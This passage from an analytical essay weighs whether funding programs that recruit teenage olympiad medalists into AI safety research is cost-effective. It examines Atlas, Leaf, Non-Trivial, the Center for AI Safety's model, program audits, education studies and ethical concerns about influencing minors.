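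The critic, a SPARC alumnus whom Atlas had rejected, asked why teenagers needed $50,000 when SPARC and ESPR attracted excellent students without it. Half the money might have drawn nearly as many good applicants. One defender replied that $50,000 lets a young person take risks, and cited the Thiel Fellowship, which gives promising young people $100,000. The comparison is not very close, because Atlas fellows could spend the money only on education and professional development.

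One of the founders polled the fellows, and 50 to 60 answered. Only seven said their parents were paying for everything, while 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. Another commenter pointed out that students had good reason to say yes if there was any chance of getting more money. The poll is decent evidence that many fellows were not rich, but it did not cover whether the scholarship changed what they later worked on.

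Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for 2023 and closed that November. In the farewell letter, co-founder Jonas Vollmer wrote that he had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but that funders were now unlikely to support this. He wrote that the program had encouraged talented students to take on ambitious projects, but that it "succeeded to a lesser degree than I initially hoped." He and other staff also thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

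The letter mentions a thorough evaluation of the program's impact but gives no results. The website has testimonials instead. One fellow calls the summer program "among the most valuable 10 days of my life," and another credits Atlas with inspiring work on a proposal for an international AI verification agency. Testimonials are the best cases, chosen by the program. Many of the 2022 fellows are still at university or have just left, so it is too early to say how many will become researchers. The only people the letter described as moving into AI safety were the staff.

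### Online courses and the one comparison group

Leaf, a British program for students of about 15 to 18, also began with residential courses and later switched to a much cheaper format. It recruits exceptional students, many through schools, and olympiad medalists are only one of the groups it seeks. Its main funder has been the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism.

| Leaf program | Format | Applicants |
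|---|---|---|
| 2021 pilot | Residential | about 70 |
| 2022 | Residential | 174 |
| Early 2023, choosing a degree | Online | 138 |
| 2023 Changemakers Fellowship | Residential | 755 |
| Late 2023, history | Online | 153 |
| Early 2024, three courses | Online | 1,563 |

Three months after the Changemakers Fellowship, Leaf surveyed both the participants and the applicants it had narrowly rejected, and adjusted for differences between them. None of the other programs seems to have done this. The design is similar to regression discontinuity and gives at least some idea of what students would have done without the program. Leaf found some positive changes, but fewer than it had expected for the money. Its director estimated that the fellowship was about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 course, and gave up residential programs indefinitely.

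The fellowship may have been no worse than the earlier course. Leaf evaluated the 2022 course less rigorously, and a comparison group tends to shrink apparent effects because it removes changes that would have happened anyway. A three-month survey also can't detect an effect that appears when students choose a doctorate or a first job. Still, the fellowship was the most carefully evaluated program here, and its results were the least encouraging.

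Leaf's online courses then did well on easier measures. In early 2024 it ran three, one on mathematics and morality, one on the dangers of AI, and one on history. The mathematics course drew five times as many applicants as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course, which implies roughly 1,200, 240 and 120 applicants. Part of the increase in applicants came from a better website and a former student's TikTok video with 100,000 views. The students who completed the most work gave the courses an average of 9 out of 10 for whether they would recommend them, and most said their career plans and their views of the world's biggest problems had changed. Of these students, 68% of those on the AI course signed up for a further course, compared with 32% of those on the other two.

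These figures show that students liked the courses and that those who chose AI wanted more of it. No rejected applicants answered the same questions, so the figures don't show how many students would have changed their plans without a course, as teenagers often do. Awkwardly, Leaf found its most promising results after it went back to a weaker kind of evidence, but the low cost makes the program easier to justify even if its effect is small. The whole cohort cost about £30,000, or £250 for each student who completed the most demanding version. A place at Atlas in 2022 cost roughly eighty times as much, not counting the scholarship.

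Leaf was still running in early 2026, with a winter session from January 19 to March 1 and a fourth course, on biology. Most students paid about $200, and those who couldn't afford it paid nothing. Its best participants could go on to Non-Trivial, an online program that is free by default and aimed more directly at students with strong academic or competition results.

Non-Trivial asks students to do research rather than read about it. Its 2026 program had an introductory stage in March and April, followed by eight weeks in July and August in which selected students worked on their own projects with a mentor and could get $1,000 grants. The strongest then competed for three $10,000 scholarships, and everyone else who reached that stage got at least $2,000. Students can work on any important problem, so how much AI safety they learn depends on the project. A summer project gives recruiters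 some evidence of whether a medalist can choose a question and stay with it, which a contest score does not. There seems to be no public figure for how many alumni have continued in research of any kind.

Recruiters could also consider a newer group, students who compete in AI contests. HSE University's *HSE Students Win International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* describes a final with 300 students from 61 countries, about as many as at the IOI. Samin has suggested that machine learning contests might be good places to find readers for his remaining books. Their contestants already know something about how AI systems work, so a program for them could focus on alignment problems instead of general reasoning. It could also keep the names of rejected applicants from the start.

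## Whether recruiting teenagers is a good use of AI safety money

The last premise of the recruiting argument is that reaching medalists does more good than spending the same money on other people. No program for teenagers has published enough to settle this, but a simple formula shows which facts a funder would need:

$$\text{cost per added researcher}=\frac{c}{p_1-p_0}$$

Here $c$ is the cost per participant, $p_1$ is a participant's chance of entering AI safety research after the program, and $p_0$ is the same participant's chance without it. If a hypothetical program costs $10,000 per student and raises the chance from 2% to 5%, each added researcher costs about $333,000 ($10,000 / 0.03).

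Organizers who counted every participant who entered the field would divide $10,000 by 0.05 and get $200,000 per entrant, but this would credit the program with the 2% who would have entered anyway. If 4% would have entered without the program, the cost per additional entrant is $1 million, even though the list of successful alumni is the same. Selective programs are especially prone to this mistake because a student who already reads about AI risk is an attractive applicant but may well enter the field without help.

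The formula also ignores how good the researchers are, when they start and whom they displace. A fuller version is

$$\text{adjusted cost}=\frac{c}{(p_1-p_0)\,q\,(1-r)^t\,(1-f)}$$

where $q$ is a recruit's output compared with an average researcher's, $r$ is the share of its value that research loses with each year of delay, $t$ is the number of years before the recruit starts, and $f$ is the share of recruits whose posts would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

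| Assumption added | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|
| None | $333,000 |
| Recruits produce twice as much as average researchers | $167,000 |
| They start in eight years, and research loses 20% of its value each year | $993,000 |
| Someone equally good would have filled half of the posts | $1,990,000 |

*Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.*

Even though these recruits are twice as good as average, they end up costing six times as much as the simple formula suggested.

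The cost per student matters just as much. The Atlas Fellowship spent roughly $77,000 on each fellow in 2022, so a three-percentage-point rise would have meant about $2.6 million per added researcher before any adjustment. Leaf's online courses were far cheaper, at £250 per student. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point, or one student in a thousand, would mean £250,000 per added researcher, but no survey of a few hundred teenagers could detect a change that small.

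### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, applied a more detailed version of this reasoning to four student programs: Atlas; the Center's own summer course for undergraduates (MLSS); a well-funded student group at a top university; and stipends for undergraduates with a research opportunity in AI safety.

The Center measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (stopping deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model). The expected total for one participant is

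$$s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,v(t)\,g(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt$$

The factor $s$ converts the person's likely job into an equivalent number of research scientists, and $a$ is ability. The integral covers 60 years and includes the time spent on research, the relevance of the topic, productivity, the discount for delay and the chance of still working in AI. The Center calculated this total with and without the program and took the difference.

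In its simplest example, a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would start in two years and work for 58. Without the program, they would all study topics of no use to safety. Ignoring discounts, the program adds an expected $0.02\times58=1.16$ years of safety research per participant, which is 11.6 years in total, or 58 per $1 million.

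| Use of the money | Budget | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year of a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Five years of a talented doctoral student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

*The Center's final estimates, after all adjustments.*

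Atlas comes last by a wide margin, only partly because its students are young. It was already last before the scores were adjusted for delay, productivity and people leaving the field, with 340 research years per $1 million, compared with 1,000 for MLSS and 18,000 for the stipends. The adjustments then cut Atlas's score about 70-fold, compared with 50-fold for MLSS and the stipends and 20-fold for the student group, which included doctoral students.

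Most of the gap comes from the cost per student. The Center initially credited every participant with 1.16 research years, which implies that it assumed about 110 Atlas fellows, at $80,000 each, and about 24 stipend holders, at $2,000 each. In the final estimates, an Atlas fellow gains about 0.4 research years and a stipend holder about 0.7, so the teenagers gain a little over half as much per person at 40 times the cost. A program that achieved Atlas's estimated benefit for $2,000 per student would score about 190, above the university group, but it is unclear whether any program could do so at that cost.

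The inputs are much less reliable than the cost figures. The Center called its assumptions "first-pass guesses," most of them made after a moment's thought. Atlas's main organizers were too busy to discuss their own assumptions, so the Center leaned optimistic where it was unsure. It also counted only technical safety research, although Atlas had broader aims.

One commenter asked why a professor counted as ten research scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one, and which inputs were based on evidence and which on the staff's opinions. Another found it odd that one year of funding for a scientist could be worth 84 years of research. The Center got this figure by imagining a scientist with ten times the average ability working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 before small discounts. A third commenter looked for the tenfold ability in the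 published code and found only ability settings of 1.

That assumption affects the comparison with Atlas, whose fellows the Center rated at only 1.1 times average ability. If the funded scientist and doctoral student were of average ability, their scores would fall to 17 and 3.5, and Atlas would score slightly higher than the doctoral student. Olympiad evidence supports only a modest increase in the fellows' rating. Among IMO participants with mathematics doctorates, the 13-point gap between the lowest bronze and the lowest gold in 2026 would correspond to about a third more papers, not ten times as many.

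The largest uncertainty is which research is useful. The Center acknowledged that switching between two reasonable views on this could change a program's estimated benefit by a factor of a thousand. The model helps show how much the price per student matters, but its exact scores mean little.

### What talent programs publish

Better data would have to come from the programs themselves. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety reviewed the published results of 17 of the field's talent programs. They included MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and AI Safety Camp. None had published data on a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

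The audit did not cover the programs for school students. Leaf's survey of applicants it had narrowly rejected has limits, but it is more evidence than any of the 17 audited programs had published.

In a survey of MATS alumni, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor suspected that people this keen would have entered the field anyway. If so, MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it changes them. The same suspicion applies to any camp whose applicants have already read about AI risk.

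One of MATS's leaders replied that the program mainly aims to get strong people into the field sooner. In a MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. He also said that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had evaluated MATS in detail but never published the results. He opposed choosing participants by lottery because the mentors are volunteers who insist on picking the strongest applicants, and because results would take 6 to 18 months.

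Getting people into research sooner is a benefit, but an alumni survey can't show how soon they would have started without the program. This defense of the programs is also weaker for teenagers, who won't take a research job for years whatever a program does. An unpublished evaluation may satisfy the funder who commissioned it, but it doesn't help anyone else decide whether to start a similar program.

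Other organizers were more receptive. ML4Good, which runs training camps, published its own impact assessment in response and said it would try to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants.

### How an olympiad program could test itself

The auditor proposed comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. Programs already have the scores, and they could look up applicants' later careers on public websites instead of running a survey. They would need applicants' consent, which they could get through a checkbox on the application form, and a parent should probably also consent for applicants under 18.

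A program for olympiad students could do this fairly easily by recording every applicant's score, contest results and existing interest in AI before making offers, and by deciding in advance what counts as success. The auditor suggested using full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision as the measure, but most 17-year-olds would be first-year undergraduates by then. The program would have to look first for earlier signs, such as a university course in AI safety or a research internship, and check careers about eight years later.

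The difficulty is the number of students. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

people. With the invented rise from 2% to 5%, that is about 585 accepted students and 585 rejected ones. A program with 30 applicants close to the cutoff on each side every year would need almost twenty years to collect them. A full regression discontinuity, which also has to estimate how outcomes change with the application score, would need even more.

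Five programs that pooled their data could collect enough students in four years, though they would still have to wait to see what careers the students chose. Measuring a more common outcome would also reduce the number of students needed. If a program raised the share of students who later did a research internship from 20% to 30%, about 290 students in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The internships wouldn't prove that anyone became a researcher, but a program that didn't increase internships would have little reason to expect more researchers.

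Admitting applicants near the cutoff by lottery would make the comparison cleaner. Some commenters on the audit thought it unfair to turn away a strong applicant by chance. Others replied that rankings near a cutoff are mostly noise, which fits the senior researcher's poor record at judging 60 juniors from a single meeting. A summer camp that doesn't depend on volunteer mentors has less reason than MATS to refuse a lottery.

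An organizer at ML4Good raised a better objection to near-miss studies, which compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff. The organizer said that the camps take 15 or more people but exist mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than all the others together, and that these studies never include them. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program. Both points are plausible, so a near-miss study is more useful for deciding whether to add places than whether to run the program at all.

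### Early programs that did change students' paths

Outside AI safety, there is good evidence that a short program can change what teenagers study. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, randomly assigned applicants to summer programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at an elite technical university in the northeastern United States. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*, the sample was 2,084 students about to start their last year of high school. Nearly all belonged to groups underrepresented in STEM, and their average mathematics score was two standard deviations above the national mean.

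The university offered a six-week residential program, a one-week residential program, and a six-month online program with a short campus visit. Within six years, 52% of the control group earned a STEM degree, compared with 64% of students offered either residential program and 55% of those offered the online one. The difference between the online group and the control group is small enough to be chance. All three programs raised the share of students who graduated from an elite college by 9 to 15 percentage points.

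These are large effects, and the one-week program increased STEM degrees as much as the six-week program did. The design's main weakness is that most of the highest-ranked applicants had no chance of landing in the control group, because the university wanted them to get a place somewhere. Cohodes and colleagues therefore had to link the residential programs to the control group through the online program, which took students from both the highest-ranked applicants and the rest. Where they could compare randomized groups directly, the results were similar.

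The gains seem to have come mainly from students learning more about applying to college and aiming higher. Medalists may benefit less, since many already get into excellent universities. The students had also chosen science before they applied, and the programs helped them finish a degree in it, so the gains don't show that a program could persuade a future number theorist to work on AI safety.

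*Early Mentors for Exceptional Students* (Calaway, 2024) followed 8,719 American students who had done extremely well in a middle-school mathematics contest. Some then had a high-school teacher who ran another contest, Math League. After adjusting for earlier scores, background and school district, Calaway found that students with such a teacher were 2.2 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate (the average was 7.9%) and 1.7 points more likely to have a research career (the average was 9.4%).

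Keen students are more likely both to join a contest and to become researchers, so these differences may overstate mentors' effect. The risk is greater because Calaway could only identify participants who had earned at least one perfect Math League score. He therefore made a second estimate using distance. Students whose middle school had a Math League high school in the same district and within five miles were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a mentor. If being near such a school affects careers only through mentoring, Calaway can use this difference to estimate mentors' effect on students who join because the contest is nearby.

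The second estimates are 22.5 percentage points for doctorates, about ten times the first estimate, and 25.2 points for research careers. The 95% ranges run from slightly below zero to about 50 points. A mentor could conceivably almost quadruple a student's chance of a doctorate, but schools with a contest may also have better teachers or more ambitious classmates. Calaway's results make it plausible that years of encouragement from an ordinary mathematics teacher can lead to a research career, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

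Awards seem to have milder effects. Moreira (2017), in *Recognizing Performance*, studied the honorable mention that Brazil's olympiad for public schools gives to the top 4% of participants in its national contest. The organizers don't tell other students how they did, so those who narrowly miss the award make a natural comparison group. IMPA, the Brazilian mathematics institute that runs the olympiad, reports that the award improved the later performance of winners and their classmates. Asmat (2021), in *Non-monetary Awards and Social Comparison in Mathematical Olympiad*, found that narrowly qualifying for a diploma at a district contest in Slovakia made students 3 percentage points more likely to compete the next year, a relative increase of 10%.

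These studies measure school results and participation, not careers. Among IMO contestants, crossing a medal threshold made little measurable difference to later careers. Recognition may matter more to a child in an ordinary school who is just discovering a talent. A project described by FAPESP, a Brazilian research funder, is meant to link olympiad records to degrees, theses and jobs. It would also compare students on either side of the award cutoffs, which could show whether the early boost lasts.

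In the experiment closest to what AI safety groups might try, Agarwal and Gaule (2026), *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, recruited 620 students nominated by olympiad organizations in 44 countries. Half were offered an 18-week online combinatorics course with live classes and graded homework, and the rest got an electronic textbook on the same material. Being offered the course raised final exam scores by 0.16 standard deviations.

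About half of the students offered a free course in a subject they already loved did almost nothing, and only 15% stayed active throughout, despite a $500 prize for the top third on the exam. Prior scores, age, country and other background information explained only about 10% of the variation in how long students persisted. An online course on AI safety could easily lose more students, and a recruiter couldn't predict which medalists would stay.

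### The case for teenagers

General outreach to schools has a poor record. Catherine Low, a former teacher, compiled reports from groups that had tried to interest high-school students in effective altruism, mostly through talks and workshops. One contributor estimated that more than five years of full-time work had led about three students to join university groups or change career plans, and most of those students were presumably still a long way from a job.

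Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks people drew the wrong lesson from failed outreach to high schoolers. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020), he argues that a few hours of talks to a barely selected group of university students would fail too. University groups do well because they choose from thousands of able students and stay in touch with them for months. The comparable programs for high schoolers are SPARC and ESPR, which look for students with strong olympiad results.

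Shlegeris also suggests that younger people may be easier to recruit because they have more free time and fewer organizations compete for their attention. He adds that people seem to become harder to recruit once they reach their thirties. In a show of hands at one of his workshops, about two-thirds of a small group had heard of effective altruism before they were 18. But everyone in the group had joined the movement, so the show of hands doesn't measure how many other teenagers heard the same ideas and forgot them.

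Commenters on his post discussed a larger survey from 2019 that is less favorable to recruiting teenagers. The most engaged members of the movement had first heard of it at a median age of 22. Engagement was highest among people who got involved at 20, and those who joined at 17 were about as engaged as those who joined at 22 or 23. This suggests that 17 is not too young, but it is no reason to prefer 17 to 20.

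A former competitor from Croatia has proposed giving one-hour talks on effective altruism at mathematics, science, logic, philosophy and debate competitions, which would cost much less than running a summer camp. Students often arrive at these contests a day or two early and attend talks. The competitor predicted that at least 5% of national and international contestants would become interested, which organizers could measure by counting how many signed up for a free book and later emails.

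This would be a sensible experiment because it would cost little. But an hour's talk is the kind of brief contact that failed in schools, and Shlegeris himself argues that selection and long engagement both matter. Taking a free book is also a much smaller step than changing careers.

### Delay and the shortage of senior people

One objection to recruiting teenagers is that they take a long time to become useful. Shlegeris calculates that if research loses 10% of its value each year, recruiting someone four years younger is worth $0.9^4$, or 66%, as much. Programs for school students would then have to be about a third cheaper than programs for university students to be as cost-effective, which he thinks is plausible.

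The conclusion depends heavily on the discount rate. At the Center for AI Safety's rate of 20%, the younger recruit is worth 41% as much, and at 30%, which the Center also considers plausible, only 24%. The Center justifies such high rates by arguing that early researchers shape a new field, so one person joining a field of three has far more influence than one joining a field of 300. A funder who expects very powerful AI within a few years has an even stronger reason to use a high rate, because the younger recruit's research might come too late to matter.

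Some researchers reply that later research could be worth more because the most important safety work will require more advanced AI systems than exist today. Others may think a medalist can contribute long before finishing a doctorate. If the value of research falls by 20% a year, work that starts three years after the program retains 51% of its value, compared with 17% for work that starts after eight. Starting within three years seems possible for the very best students. AI tools might shorten their training further, but may also take over the tasks that beginners now do.

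A second objection is that the field has greater need of other kinds of people. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent constraints, concludes that it is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build organizations. She estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If so, many of the posts open to a new researcher already have several good applicants, and $f$ in the cost formula is high. Each beginner also needs supervision from the scarce mentors, and no program's budget accounts for the mentors' time. The leader of MATS who answered the audit also said that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows.

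Advocates can answer that every senior researcher was once a junior one, and that an exceptional medalist isn't interchangeable with the next applicant. Both are true, but a 17-year-old takes even longer to become a mentor than to become a researcher, so the prospect of more mentors doesn't address a funder's worry about delay. The argument that medalists are exceptional is stronger, but it depends on the second premise, that medals predict success in alignment research, for which there is no direct evidence.

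### Narrow recruitment and influence over minors

A field that recruits through olympiads will get mostly boys who like contests and had access to training. Recruiters can reply that olympiads would be only one route among several, and that adding philosophy or debate competitions would broaden the mix. Calaway's work suggests looking for talented students who have been overlooked. He estimates that at American public high schools that never had a Math League mentor, about 55% of the students who could excel in a national contest go undiscovered. A school pays $100 a year to enter Math League and $184 to enter the national contest. Finding these students may change more lives than competing for medalists whom universities and trading firms already know, although few of the students found this way would end up in AI safety.

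The hardest objection is about how recruiting influences teenagers. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, one commenter said that good students often try to please authority figures and may sincerely endorse views that they later drop. Another thought recruiting minors was more ethically doubtful than recruiting university students. This commenter had a very good experience at ESPR, starting at 17, but knew others who had a bad one. Shlegeris worries that some young people lose interest in mathematics and other hobbies because they feel they must work on something important, or become disoriented by thinking about AI risk.

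Programs for teenagers also carry a risk of abuse. Shlegeris mentioned it only briefly, and a commenter objected that ESPR had failed to protect its students from someone later credibly accused of serious abuse. The commenter thought nobody should expand such programs without strong assurance that organizers had learned from that failure.

Supporters of outreach reply that other people will influence teenagers anyway, and that recruiters can inform them and let them decide. A commenter answered that most teenagers never face such a deliberate effort to shape their values, which seems right. A course is easier to defend than a camp designed to produce recruits if it teaches how AI systems work, presents serious disagreement about the risks, and tells parents what it covers. Online teaching removes some dangers of residential programs but still needs rules about private contact between adults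 and students. Good safeguards cost money, and a program that can't afford them shouldn't run, even if it would produce researchers cheaply.

### Recruiting older people instead

Delay changes how much a funder can afford to spend. As an invented example, suppose a funder would pay $500,000 for an additional researcher who started today, and a program raises participants' chance of entering the field by three percentage points, whatever their age.

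| Participants | Years before they start | Value left at 20% a year | Most the funder should spend per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| School students | 8 | 17% | $2,500 |
| Undergraduates | 4 | 41% | $6,100 |
| Doctoral students | 2 | 64% | $9,600 |
| Experienced engineers | 1 | 80% | $12,000 |

To justify the same spending per person, a program for school students would have to raise the chance by about 2.4 times as much as a program for undergraduates. The longer careers of younger recruits hardly matter at this discount rate, because a year of research two decades from now is worth about 1% of a year of research today.

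A program's effect will vary with participants' age. Undergraduates can try a research project before committing themselves. Doctoral students have already shown they can do research, and some could change topic without changing supervisor, though others have funding that ties them to a subject. Experienced engineers may have high salaries to replace, but they can start soon, and some could do the management that Żurek finds scarce. There seem to be no comparison-group results for any of these groups, so a funder choosing among them has good information about delay and price but very little about $p_1-p_0$.

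A funder who thinks medals predict research success also doesn't have to reach medalists while they are still at school. Their medals will still be on record at 19, and many of them will be at a few universities, especially MIT. A student group there can reach them for roughly $2,300 per participant, going by the Center for AI Safety's figures. Waiting two years to contact them needn't delay their research, since they would have spent those years finishing school and starting a degree anyway.

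Most medalists choose mathematics, which leaves them free to move into computer science later, so waiting is unlikely to leave them with the wrong degree. But waiting would miss students who never reach those universities, a particular risk for contestants from poorer countries. Help at 17 with applications, fees and travel could matter a great deal to them, and judging by the American summer programs, advice about where to apply can be the most valuable part of that help.
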